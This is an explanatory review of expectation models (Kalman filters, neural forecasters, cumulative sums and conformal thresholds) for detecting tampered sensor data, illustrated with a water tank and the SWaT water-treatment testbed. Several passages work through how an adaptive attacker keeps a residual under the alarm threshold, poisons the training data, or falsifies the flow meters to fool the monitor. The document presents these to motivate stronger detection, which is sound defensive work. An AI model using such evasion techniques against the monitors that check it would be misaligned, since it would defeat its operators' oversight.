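# Expectation models: using predictions to detect deceptive data

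## What an expectation model is and what it defends against

An expectation model runs beside a main detector and predicts what the detector's data, or the detector itself, should look like if nothing is wrong. The main detector is the model whose output a system acts on, such as a classifier that sorts images or a program that estimates the state of a power grid from its meters. The system treats a large gap between prediction and observation as a sign of possible tampering with the data. Different fields use different names for this arrangement (observer, monitor, novelty detector, anomaly detector, world model), and "expectation model" covers them all.

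A main detector can be accurate on honest data and still be easy to fool. For example, an image classifier may sort ordinary photographs almost without error but fail on an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model make a mistake. The expectation model is meant to detect that something about such an input does not match its predictions.

### The parts, shown on a water tank

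Suppose a tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and a sensor that reports the water level every five minutes. The main detector in this example is just a rule that classifies any level between 1 and 3 metres as safe. At noon the sensor reads 2.00 m. Each minute, 0.5 cubic metres of water flow in and 0.3 cubic metres flow out, so in five minutes the tank gains one cubic metre, or 10 cm of depth. The expectation model adds that 10 cm to the last reading and forecasts 2.10 m for 12:05.

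When the new reading arrives at 12:05, the main detector checks it, and the system subtracts the forecast from it to get the residual. If the reading is 2.11 m, the residual is 1 cm, which ripples on the surface could easily produce. If someone has frozen the sensor's signal, the reading is 2.00 m again. The main detector passes it because 2.00 m is a safe level, but the residual is minus 10 cm. The system turns the residual into a surprise score, a number that is higher the less expected the observation was. Here the score is the size of the residual, and the system raises an alarm if it exceeds an alarm threshold of, say, 5 cm. The threshold also determines the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine inputs that the system flags.

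*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) calls a reading like the frozen one a contextual anomaly. The value is well within the normal range, and only its context makes it anomalous. For example, a mean daily temperature below freezing is normal in Antarctica but anomalous in the Amazon. The paper writes normal behaviour as p(x | t), the conditional probability density of the value x given the context t. The main detector in the example ignores t.

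The tank forecast predicts the data. An expectation model can also predict the main detector's outputs. If a car's camera system has labelled the last twenty frames "stop sign" and the car has barely moved, the next label should be "stop sign" too, so a sudden "speed limit" is a residual even if the picture looks fine to a person. A third option is to predict the main detector's internal activity, which in a neural network is the layers of intermediate numbers it computes before producing a label. Genuine stop signs tend to produce similar numbers in those layers, so an input that reaches the same label through an unusual pattern stands out. An attacker can get past a forecast of the data by supplying plausible data, but getting past a model of internal activity requires reproducing the pattern that genuine inputs leave inside the network.

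### Faults, deceptions and three attackers

A sensor that sticks and a sensor that someone has frozen can produce exactly the same reading, but faults and attacks can differ over time. Suppose the level sensor is noisy and errs by up to 3 cm, sometimes high and sometimes low. Those errors do not build up. If an attacker instead reports every level 3 cm below the forecast, the errors accumulate, because each false reading becomes the starting point of the next forecast. After 55 minutes the water stands at 3.10 m, past the safe limit, while the reported level is 2.77 m and no surprise score has exceeded 3 cm. This is a stealthy attack, a manipulation that does harm while keeping the surprise score below the alarm threshold. It works because the attacker deliberately makes every error in the same direction.

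*Counter Deception* (Courand, 1989), a progress report for the US Office of Naval Research, defines deception for expert systems, which are programs that draw conclusions from rules and can show their reasoning. Such a system is deceived only if it delivers its assessment, the assessment contains errors that result from the enemy's intentional actions, and those errors give the enemy an advantage through the defender's response. The definition excludes honest mistakes and biases in the design. It also excludes overloading the system until it delivers nothing, which Courand calls defeating it.

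In Courand's example, satellite observations have taught an analyst that maintaining one Typhoon-class submarine takes between 8 and 13 units of time. The bay could secretly service two in that period if the crew powered down the first submarine, switched on a decoy with the same infrared signature, towed the first boat out and the second in, and later brought the first one back so that it could leave under its own power in full view. Every observation would fit the analyst's expectation, because a deceiver can imitate the patterns from which the expectation was learned. Courand judged automated detection of deception "not feasible" and proposed tools to help a human analyst construct such alternative stories. Courand supports that judgment with argument and a hypothetical case rather than an experiment, but the difficulty is real because good deceptions are designed to look plausible.

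An attacker's success depends on what they know and what they can tamper with. In the tank example, an attacker who knows only the main detector knows the safe band but nothing about the forecast. They would expect freezing the sensor at 2.00 m to work, but it fails within five minutes.

An adaptive attacker also knows the expectation model and designs the manipulation against both, as in the steady 3 cm example. Courand remarked that a copy of the system makes the enemy's problem much simpler, but that an effective deceiver can do without one. A rough idea of what the defender considers normal may well be enough.

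Some attackers can also poison the expectation model, which means feeding it data that changes what it learns to treat as normal. If the model estimates the tank's usual rate of filling from past readings, someone who falsifies a month of them can make that estimate too low. Ruff and colleagues describe the unintentional version, which they call contamination. The training data then contain a share 1 − η of normal cases and a share η of undetected anomalies, perhaps because a machine had begun to wear out before recording started. The larger η is, the more the learned boundary of normality shifts to include the anomalies. A poisoner can choose these anomalies. The attacker's powers are not strictly cumulative, since someone may be able to corrupt the training data without knowing how the model uses them.

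### What each method takes for granted about normal data

Nearly all expectation models learn from normal data alone, because examples of attacks are scarce and those available never cover the next attack. Ruff and colleagues formalize the idea these models share. Anomalies are the points where the density of normal data, p(x), is at or below some threshold τ, and −log p(x) can serve as the surprise score. This assumes that most normal data lie in a region small enough to map, and the families of methods differ in how they map it.

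Density methods estimate p(x) directly. The simplest fits a bell curve in several dimensions and measures how far a point lies from the mean, adjusting for correlations between the variables. Real data may not have that shape, and the number of samples that more flexible classical estimators need grows exponentially with the number of variables. Neural networks reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Ruff and colleagues note that normalizing flows, which are networks that compute the density exactly, often assign high likelihood to anomalous inputs.

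Distance methods skip the density and ask how far a point lies from its neighbours. They assume, as *adVAE* (2019) puts it, that normal data are tightly clustered and that anomalies occur far from their nearest neighbours. Everything then hangs on the measure of distance. In raw pixels a white cat can be closer to a white dog than to most other cats. (One-class classifiers, a close relative, draw a boundary around the normal data directly.)

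Reconstruction methods train a model to compress normal data and rebuild them. The surprise score is the reconstruction error, the distance between an input and its rebuilt copy, usually squared. These methods rely on normal data having some simple structure that anomalies lack, so that compression loses more of the important details of an anomaly than of a normal input. They fail when the model also rebuilds anomalies well, which a model with unlimited capacity could do by learning to copy its input.

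Prediction methods, such as the one in the tank example, forecast an observation from its past or its surroundings. Ruff and colleagues do not count them as a separate family, but the conditional density p(x | t) describes them well. These methods assume that the context constrains the observation and that the relationship between them stays the same. Drift, a change over time in the distribution of the data, breaks the second assumption even when everyone is honest. If a pump wears out and the model is not updated, the residuals grow.

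*Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport* (2026) cites the "inherent brittleness" of such assumptions as its reason for correcting existing detectors instead of proposing another. For deception, the more troubling assumption is about the anomalies. Ruff and colleagues point out that several standard methods implicitly treat anomalies as equally likely to appear anywhere in the space of possible data. That is a fair default for faults. A deceiver's data also come from a different process than normal data, but the deceiver will try to place them where normal data are dense. A method's good record at catching faults is therefore weak evidence that it will catch attacks.

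### Where the idea comes from

Formal definitions of "discordant observations" go back to the nineteenth century. The standard version of the tank's scheme in control engineering uses an observer, a copy of the plant's equations that runs in parallel with the plant. It receives the same commands as the plant and computes what the sensors should read. The residual is the difference between the actual and computed readings, and a move away from zero suggests a leak or a failing sensor. Such faults aren't deliberate, so engineers could assume they wouldn't adapt to the observer.

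Dorothy Denning's 1987 model of intrusion detection applies a similar comparison to computer users, some of whom might be hostile. It keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares every new entry in the system's log with the matching profile, and reports anomalies. It also updates the profiles, because people's habits change, but this means a patient intruder can avoid detection by changing behaviour slowly enough for the changes to become part of the profile.

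Psychologists and accounting researchers have also studied how people respond to a violated expectation. In *Detecting Deception*, Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001) gave 24 audit partners four cases to review, each about a real company that had, unknown to the partners, committed financial fraud. Many partners missed the manipulations, and a small number caught them consistently. Since individual auditors rarely encounter fraud, Johnson and colleagues attribute the successes to a habit from everyday life of interpreting an inconsistency by considering what the other side wants and could have done to get it. They built a computer model that follows this strategy, and it detected the frauds. When they added flaws modelled on each partner's errors, the models accounted for 84 of the 96 observations (24 partners times four cases). Because the flaws came from the same errors the models were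 meant to explain, this fit is weaker evidence than it appears. The experiment also included no honest companies, so it cannot distinguish skill at detecting fraud from a tendency to suspect every company.

*Errors in Detecting Financial Deception* (Grazioli, 1998) reports an earlier experiment in which 18 loan officers thought aloud while rating a company whose accounts were doctored. Only four recognised the application as misleading. These four were not significantly better at noticing anomalies, but they were better at interpreting them. The other officers tended to accept a manipulated figure as genuine or to read it as a sign of weak business, and made such errors 0.91 times per opportunity, against 0.18 for the successful four. Four people is a tiny group, but the pattern matters for machines as well, because a large residual alone does not establish deception.

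Suspicion alone is not enough to detect deception reliably. Grazioli (2004), in *Where did they go wrong*, sent 80 MBA students either to a genuine commercial website or to a copy with six deceptive changes. Prompting them to consider deception helped only weakly, while skill at evaluating the suspicion strongly distinguished students who judged the site correctly from those who did not. A more specific prompt seems to work better. Simon (2008), in the dissertation *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification*, had some of 85 auditors connect warning signs to management's goals before listing ways management might be committing fraud. These auditors named an average of 2.26 relevant risks, compared with 1.61 for the others, but did not name significantly more risks overall.

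### Why the second model has to differ from the first

An expectation model that shares the main detector's information, features and assumptions tends to make the same mistakes. The chance that a manipulation evades both is the chance that it evades the main detector multiplied by the chance that it evades the expectation model *given that it has evaded the main detector*. If the main detector misses one manipulation in ten and the expectation model independently misses one in five, two in a hundred evade both. If the expectation model is a copy of the main detector, ten in a hundred do.

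Even this is too optimistic against an adaptive attacker, because they do not choose manipulations at random. Security against such an attacker depends on whether any input both fools the main detector and keeps the surprise score below the threshold, and on how hard that input is to find.

In the tank, the extra information comes from the flow meters, which the main detector does not use. The attacker must also falsify the flow readings to freeze the reported level at 2.00 m without an alarm. If the inflow meter reports 0.3 cubic metres a minute instead of 0.5, the forecast becomes 2.00 m and the residual is zero. So the meters help only as long as the attacker cannot tamper with their readings, and a flow meter on the same cable as the level sensor adds little protection.

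Features work in a similar way. Ruff and colleagues note that the compression inside a deep network can create "blind spots", regions of input space where differences between inputs disappear. An expectation model that takes its features from the main detector has the same blind spots. One that works on raw pixels avoids them but has the white cat problem instead. As for assumptions, a density model of the tank's past levels would accept 2.00 m at any hour, whereas the forecast accepts it only when the flows allow it.

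An expectation model has to be accurate on honest data as well as different from the main detector. A model that disagreed with the detector at random would be about as different as possible, but it would produce too many false alarms for the operators to handle.

Auditors have a version of this problem. Simon cites evidence that they anchor on the client's reported numbers, which keeps their expectations too close to the figures they should be checking. Writing down expectations before seeing the results is the obvious remedy, but it brought no significant benefit in Simon's experiment. The auditors who did it didn't find more of the relevant risks or list more deviations. Simon suggests that the comparison group may have formed expectations unprompted, as auditing standards already require. Another possible reason is that the auditors who wrote down their expectations worked from the client's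 own third-quarter ratios and the same case file as everyone else, so the exercise gave them no information that the others lacked.

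## Forecasting the next sensor reading

The tank forecast in the previous section treated the last reading as exact and added the net inflow to it. Real level sensors are noisy, and pumps and valves rarely move exactly as much water as their meters show. An expectation model for a working plant therefore has to estimate both the next reading and how large the residual can be when the data is genuine. The Kalman filter, which control engineers have used since the 1960s, does both. It estimates the state of a system from noisy readings and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate.

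### The Kalman filter as an expectation model

The filter assumes that the plant follows two equations:

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ₋₁ + wₜ₋₁

yₜ = C xₜ + vₜ

The state xₜ lists the quantities at time t that determine what the plant does next, such as the true water levels. The control input uₜ lists the commands to pumps and valves, and yₜ lists the sensor readings. The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B how the control input changes it, and C what readings a given state produces. The last terms are random. wₜ is disturbance in the process and vₜ is sensor noise, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero and covariance matrices Q and R. (A covariance matrix holds the variance of each quantity and a measure of how each pair varies together.)

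At every step the filter makes these calculations:

| Step | Formula |
|---|---|
| Forecast the state | x⁻ₜ = A x⁺ₜ₋₁ + B uₜ₋₁ |
| Forecast the uncertainty | P⁻ₜ = A P⁺ₜ₋₁ Aᵀ + Q |
| Subtract the forecast reading to get the residual | rₜ = yₜ − C x⁻ₜ |
| Find the covariance the residual should have | Sₜ = C P⁻ₜ Cᵀ + R |
| Compute the surprise score | qₜ = rₜᵀ Sₜ⁻¹ rₜ |
| Compute the gain | Kₜ = P⁻ₜ Cᵀ Sₜ⁻¹ |
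| Correct the state | x⁺ₜ = x⁻ₜ + Kₜ rₜ |
| Correct the uncertainty | P⁺ₜ = (I − Kₜ C) P⁻ₜ |

A superscript minus marks an estimate made before the new reading arrives, and a plus marks one made after. P is the covariance of the error in the state estimate, I is the identity matrix and ᵀ means transpose. The gain K sets how far the filter moves its estimate towards the reading.

The tank has one state, its level in centimetres, so every matrix is a single number. A and C are 1, and B u is the 10 cm that the inflow adds. Suppose unmetered disturbances have a variance of 1 cm² per five-minute step and the sensor noise has a variance of 2 cm². The variance of the predicted level then settles at P⁻ = 2 cm², which gives S = 4 cm² and K = 0.5, so residuals from genuine readings have a standard deviation of 2 cm. A reading of 2.11 m against the forecast of 2.10 m scores 1²/4 = 0.25, while the frozen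 reading of 2.00 m scores 10²/4 = 25.

The filter then moves its estimate only halfway to the frozen reading, to 2.05 m. The next forecast is 2.15 m, and if the sensor still reports 2.00 m, the residual grows to 15 cm. The steady 3 cm attack also becomes slower, because only half of each 3 cm error enters the next forecast. It still goes undetected, because a 3 cm residual scores only 2.25.

### Why the score follows a chi-square distribution

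Substituting the second equation into the residual gives

rₜ = C(xₜ − x⁻ₜ) + vₜ

The first term is the error in the state forecast, with covariance C P⁻ₜ Cᵀ. The second is the noise in the new sensor reading, which is independent of that error and has covariance R. If the model is right and nobody has tampered with the data, the residual is therefore normal with mean zero and covariance Sₜ.

Multiplying rₜ by Sₜ^(−1/2) rescales the residuals and removes the correlations between them. With p sensors, the result is p independent normal numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score qₜ is the sum of their squares, so by definition it follows a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom, which has mean p and variance 2p. With one sensor, scores from honest data exceed 3.84 5% of the time and 6.63 1% of the time. A score as high as the frozen tank's 25 would occur by chance less than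 once in a million readings.

If an attacker adds a list of errors a to the readings, the expected score rises by aᵀ Sₜ⁻¹ a. The increase depends on the size of the errors and on how well they match the usual correlations between the residuals. Take two level sensors whose residuals each have a variance of 4 cm² and a correlation of 0.9. If both read 2 cm too high, the expected score rises by about 1.1. If one reads 2 cm too high and the other 2 cm too low, it rises by 20, although neither error is unusual by itself.

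All of this assumes that the equations are linear, the noise is normal and the matrices are correct. For plants that are far from linear, *zkSTAR* (Ramanan, Yamana and colleagues, 2025) uses an extended Kalman filter. A trained neural network makes the forecast, and its slopes at the current estimate replace the matrices. The chi-square distribution is then only an approximation. In a test on data from HAI, an industrial testbed, the score crossed the threshold either during a 164-second attack or in the three minutes after it. The researchers included those three minutes because the model was slow to react.

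### Where the model comes from

Engineers can derive the equations from physics or fit them to data. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, write the physics of a tank as

area × dL/dt = total inflow − total outflow

where L is the level. This is the mass balance behind the tank forecast, here applied every five seconds. A second kind of rule covers equipment: a running pump passes roughly its nominal flow and a stopped pump passes none. These rules hold only where the plant has meters, and switching a pump can break them for a moment.

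Fitting the equations to recorded data is called system identification. In *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026) fitted a Kalman filter to seven days of attack-free data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore. They found that a state of 12 numbers was enough. They also checked that successive residuals were uncorrelated during normal operation, as residuals should be if the filter has used all the information in earlier readings.

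The simplest data-driven forecaster is an autoregressive model, which predicts the next reading as a weighted sum of recent ones plus a constant. It needs no record of the control commands, which is convenient for an outside monitor, but past readings alone cannot show that a valve has just opened. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, found that models using both commands and readings worked better than those using readings alone. Where the commands were unavailable, using several correlated sensors together worked better than forecasting each one from its own past.

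### Learned forecasters

A recurrent network takes in one set of readings at a time and updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that carries information forward. The hidden state serves the same purpose as the Kalman filter's state, but its update is nonlinear and learned from data. The usual version for plants is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), in which learned gates control how much of the old state to keep, how much of the new reading to add and how much to pass on. Engineers train the network on data from normal operation to predict the next value of every sensor, adjusting it to reduce the squared forecast error.

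A transformer takes in a whole window of recent readings at once. For each time step, a mechanism called attention computes weights for the earlier steps and uses them to combine those steps' contents, so a valve that opened forty seconds ago can count for more than the latest, uneventful reading. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) apply attention first across time for each sensor and then across sensors, where they keep only the six strongest connections for each one. They too train on data they assume to be normal.

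Autoencoders reconstruct a window of readings, including the latest ones, instead of forecasting the next reading. A falsified reading is therefore part of the input from which the autoencoder computes its expectation, and the network may simply copy it. Kreso and colleagues give this as a reason why reconstruction models miss small manipulations. A forecaster makes its prediction before the reading arrives, though false readings do affect its later predictions.

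*ISTGPT* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) builds the relationships between devices into its model to make copying less likely to succeed. GPT-4o, a language model, used the plant's documents, diagrams and operating data to draft a map of which sensors and actuators influence each other. A network that passes information along this map feeds an LSTM encoder and decoder, which rebuild the window. Detection performance fell by half without a stage that checked the map against the plant's documents and corrected it.

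With dozens of sensors, the designer also has to turn many errors into one decision. The Kalman filter does this using the matrix S, which these networks don't produce. Koistinen and colleagues take the squared error for each measurement and a separate penalty for wrong on/off states, then average over all 51 sensors and actuators. Averaging smooths out noise but dilutes a false reading on a single sensor, because that sensor's error gets only 1/51 of the weight.

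Zhang and colleagues instead give each sensor its own score. They measure the gap between the window and its copy in three ways, rescale each measure by its median and typical spread, and add them with chosen weights. They flag any sensor whose score exceeds the threshold, which tells the operator where to look. But every sensor adds another chance of a false alarm. If 51 independent sensors each cross the threshold in 0.1% of honest windows, at least one does so in about 5% of them. Neither method accounts for which errors normally occur together, although that information made the opposed errors in the two-sensor example stand out.

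### The SWaT testbed and its attacks

Most of these models are tested on data from the same water treatment plant, SWaT. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, ran the plant continuously for 11 days and recorded 51 sensors and actuators every second. It treats about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, from raw water intake through chemical dosing, fine filtration, dechlorination and reverse osmosis to storage of the treated water. Small industrial computers receive the readings and switch the pumps and valves, but they don't detect attacks. Researchers do that by running separate models on the recorded data.

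The plant ran normally for the first seven days. During the last four, the researchers launched 36 attacks by intercepting data on the plant's network and changing it before it reached the controllers. Twenty-six attacks targeted one point in one stage, 4 targeted several points in one stage, and 6 spanned more than one stage. The attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour.

One attack resembled the frozen sensor in the tank example. The researchers shut off the pump that empties the raw water tank and held the reported level at 700 mm for 12 minutes to try to make the tank overflow. A mass balance would have predicted a rising level. In another attack, they raised a reported level to 1,100 mm, so the controller kept pumping water out while the real level fell below the low mark. If this had continued, it could have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps.

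The data have some awkward features. After the overflow attack, the plant took nearly two hours to settle, so a model could raise an alarm about a real disturbance after the attack had officially ended. The "normal" days also include about five hours when the plant was filling from empty. The number of attacks varies by source. iTrust, the centre that distributes the data, lists 41 on its *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page, while later papers use 35, 36 or 41.

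### What the forecasters detected

Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) described an early neural forecaster for SWaT, a recurrent network, in *Anomaly Detection in Cyber Physical Systems Using Recurrent Neural Networks*. The network predicted the readings, and a running sum of its errors triggered the alarm. They reported that it caught most of the attacks with few false alarms and identified the sensor under attack. Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017) compared a deep network with a one-class classifier on the 36 SWaT attacks. *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* later reported detecting 31 of the 36, with three false alarms, using convolutional and recurrent forecasters.

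Newer papers mostly report precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged moments that belong to an attack, and recall is the share of attack moments the model flags. F1 is their harmonic mean. Besides the Kalman filter and ISTGPT, the table includes several standard networks from *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) and a digital twin (a simulated copy of the plant) from *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026).

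| Model on SWaT | Source | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | Kreso and colleagues | 91.0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| TranAD (transformer) | Kreso and colleagues | 88.5% | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| Digital twin | *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* | not given here | 83.1% | 89.2% |
| Autoencoder | *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* | 96.0% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
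| LSTM | *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* | 97.9% | 92.3% | 94.8% |
| Transformer | *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* | 96.9% | 94.9% | 95.9% |
| ISTGPT | Zhang and colleagues | 97.7% | 92.6% | 95.1% |

These scores are not a reliable ranking of the methods. GDN, a graph network that two of the papers use for comparison, has an F1 of 81.0% in Kreso and colleagues' tests and 88.1% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. That gap is ten times the difference between the Kalman filter and TranAD. Zhang and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, which requires examples of attacks that a new plant would not have.

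Models can detect fewer attacks than their F1 scores suggest. Koistinen and colleagues tested an autoencoder with an F1 of 72% and found that it detected only 5 of 41 attacks. One long attack supplies more than 40% of the attack data, so a model that detects it can get a high F1 while missing almost all the others. Their own attention model detected 15 attacks. When they set the alarm to respond to sudden rises in the anomaly score, it detected 20, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

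Even a 0.1% false-alarm rate is high for a monitor that runs continuously. If the monitor produces a score every ten seconds, that rate means a false alarm about every three hours, whereas Koistinen and colleagues cite a view that one in six months can already be too many. Kreso and colleagues aimed for 1%. If their filter produces a score every second, that allows 864 flagged seconds on an ordinary day, although many of these would belong to the same episode because the windows overlap.

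*Ti-iLSTM* (2026) is unusual in reporting full counts. Its small LSTM caught 13,387 of 13,495 anomalous sequences and wrongly flagged 342 of 16,496 normal ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The anomalies were violations of the plant's control logic and made up 45% of the test sequences. Attacks are far rarer in a real plant, so a much larger share of alarms would be false at the same false-alarm rate.

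The papers also report different detection speeds. For attack 41, a gradual manipulation of a tank level, Kreso and colleagues report detection delays of 43.5 seconds for the Kalman filter and 88 seconds for TranAD, while the attention model of Koistinen and colleagues took about 38 minutes. Part of the difference may come from the stricter false-alarm limit that Koistinen and colleagues used. Their threshold is also less sensitive to slow changes by design.

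### Physical and learned models compared

A mass balance needs only the floor area of the tank and trustworthy flow meters, but it misses manipulations that stay within the normal noise or occur in parts of the plant without meters. Five rules of this kind, which Nijsse and colleagues extracted automatically from clean data, caught 12 of 35 SWaT attacks, and nine rules caught 20. An identified Kalman filter covers more sensors but, like the neural networks, needs days of clean records. It runs much faster than the networks do. On an ordinary processor, Kreso and colleagues' filter took 0.12 milliseconds per step, while TranAD took 75.

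When a mass balance fails, an operator can see that the level did not rise although water was flowing in. A fitted Kalman filter still gives residuals in the units of each sensor, but the 12 numbers in its state need not correspond to any level or pressure. A neural network gives the operator a list of sensors with large errors, and the sensor with the largest error may be far from the attack. When the researchers falsified a pressure reading that controls filter cleaning in SWaT, the attention model's alarm came from a flow meter several stages away. Koistinen and colleagues examined 20 alarms and judged that 15 pointed to the attacked device or one directly affected by it. They also judged that in 12, the connections the model weighted most strongly agreed at least partly with the real chain of causes, though they describe themselves as non-experts in the plant.

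Physical rules also cope better with genuine changes in the plant, at least when the meters record them. If demand doubles, the level falls faster, but the outflow meter records the extra flow that explains it. The rules of Nijsse and colleagues rejected none of 25 batches of honest data from three water systems, though a test on whole batches doesn't give an hourly false-alarm rate. Unmetered changes can still break the rules. In the first half hour of one SWaT recording, staff were draining a tank for maintenance, and its level changed while the meters showed no flow. iTrust later released a version without that half hour. A linear Kalman filter describes the plant only near its usual operating point, and Kreso and colleagues warn that large changes of operating mode may set off temporary false alarms.

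Learned models can go wrong without any visible change of mode. Koistinen and colleagues trained their network on the 2015 data and applied it to six attack-free days from 2017. It raised three or four false alarms an hour, many of them from the same few sensors, including a conductivity meter. Resetting the alarm threshold with the 2017 data lowered the false-alarm rate, but the model then failed to detect attacks effectively in the 2019 recordings. A new network trained on the 2017 data had the same problem. The test is small, since the 2019 recordings contain only about a dozen attacks, but it shows that a low false-alarm rate after recalibration is not evidence that a model can still detect attacks.

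## Deciding when a prediction error is an alarm

A forecaster produces a nonzero residual for almost every reading, so the system needs a rule for deciding which residuals justify an alarm. Every rule trades missed attacks against false alarms, but some achieve a much better tradeoff than others with the same residuals.

### Single readings and running sums

The simplest rule checks each residual separately and raises an alarm if it is more than 3 standard deviations from zero. For a single sensor, this is the same as a threshold of 9 on the chi-square score. If honest residuals are normal and independent, 0.27% of them fall outside that range, which is about one false alarm in 370 readings. The tank has a reading every five minutes, so a false alarm would occur about every 31 hours.

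This rule is slow to catch small, steady errors. Suppose an attacker shifts every residual by 1 standard deviation, which is 2 cm in the tank. The chance that a reading crosses the threshold rises to only 2.3%, so the alarm takes 44 readings on average, or three hours and forty minutes. Forty slightly low readings in a row would be strong evidence of a bias, but the rule tests each reading separately.

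A cumulative sum does combine them:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k)

Here rₜ is the residual in standard deviations and Sₜ is a running total (not the covariance matrix S from the previous section). The system raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k at every step keeps the total near zero while the residuals are only noise. The total can't go below zero, so a long run of low residuals doesn't delay detecting a later rise. A second sum, with −rₜ in place of rₜ, catches errors in the other direction. Engineers usually set k to half the bias they most want to catch.

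*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives the average number of readings before each rule raises an alarm:

| Steady bias in the residuals (standard deviations) | Single threshold of 3 | Two-sided cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest data) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

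The cumulative sum detects a bias of 1 in about a quarter of the time the single threshold takes, and it raises fewer false alarms. The single threshold is slightly faster at detecting large jumps, so engineers often run both.

In the steady attack on the tank, every reported level is 3 cm below the forecast. Each residual is −1.5 standard deviations, so the sum for low readings grows by 1 each time. It passes 5 at the sixth false reading, at 12:30, when the water is at 2.60 m and well before it passes the 3 m limit. If the attacker stayed within 1 cm of the forecast, k would cancel every error and the sum would stay at zero, but the damage would also build up more slowly.

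A cumulative sum works only if the bias persists in the residuals, and a Kalman filter can remove it from them. Suppose the level sensor reads a constant 3 cm too low. The tank's filter moves its estimate halfway towards each false reading, so the estimate approaches the wrong level and the residuals shrink from 3 cm to 1.5 cm and then 0.75 cm. Without noise, the sum peaks at 1.25 and then falls.

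### Setting a threshold from honest data

The figures in the table assume normal, independent residuals with a known standard deviation. A neural forecaster's errors may be nothing like that. Conformal calibration avoids assuming a particular distribution by comparing each new score with scores from real honest data. Engineers set aside n honest readings that the model did not train on and compute the surprise score of each. For every new reading, the system then calculates

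p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is no greater than the false-alarm rate the engineers have chosen. With 999 calibration scores and a rate of 0.1%, the new score has to be higher than all 999.

The method needs the calibration data and the honest live data to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. An honest new score then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being higher than all 999 calibration scores. The false-alarm rate is therefore right however poor the forecaster is, but a useless forecaster's alarms won't help the operator distinguish deceptive data from honest data.

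A strict false-alarm limit requires a lot of calibration data because, with n calibration readings, p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), as *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes. An operator who wants at most one false alarm in six months needs about six months of clean readings just for calibration. The guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that alarms on different readings are dependent because they share one calibration set. If the 999 readings had unusually small errors, the threshold will be too low for as long as the engineers keep it. About one set in twenty would give a false-alarm rate above 0.3%, three times the target. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* offers a correction for unlucky sets.

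Honest plant data often break the assumption of exchangeability. Successive readings resemble each other, and drift makes this year's readings differ from last year's. (ConfGuard, which a later section describes, calibrates on whole machine histories instead of single readings.)

An attack breaks the assumption more directly because the attacker chooses the readings, so they are no longer random draws from the source that produced the calibration scores. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) assumes that honest inputs follow the calibration distribution but allows outliers to follow any distribution. The guarantee therefore limits alarms on honest data but does not ensure a minimum detection rate. An attacker who keeps every score near the middle of the calibration scores will get a p-value of about 0.5.

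*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that outliers in the calibration data make the standard test too cautious. If one of the 999 scores in the example is an extreme score from an unnoticed attack, the monitor will miss every later attack that scores lower.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor with a very low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose attackers have manipulated 10 of a million inputs. The monitor detects 99% of manipulated inputs and flags 0.1% of honest ones. On average it raises 9.9 real alarms and 1,000 false ones. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

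P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01

So about 1% of alarms are real. Perfect detection would barely change this, since it would add only a tenth of an alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 would raise the share of real alarms to 9%, and cutting it to 1 in 100,000 would raise the share to about half.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked through a similar case for a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the monitor detects every intrusion. Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring alarms long before false alarms became that common. No experiments had then tested this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and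 similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false.

Research on detecting human deception has often ignored the base rate of deception. *Advancing the Assessment of Automated Deception Detection Systems* (Twitchell and Fuller, 2019) shows that this omission makes screening systems look more accurate and useful than they are when few people intend to deceive.

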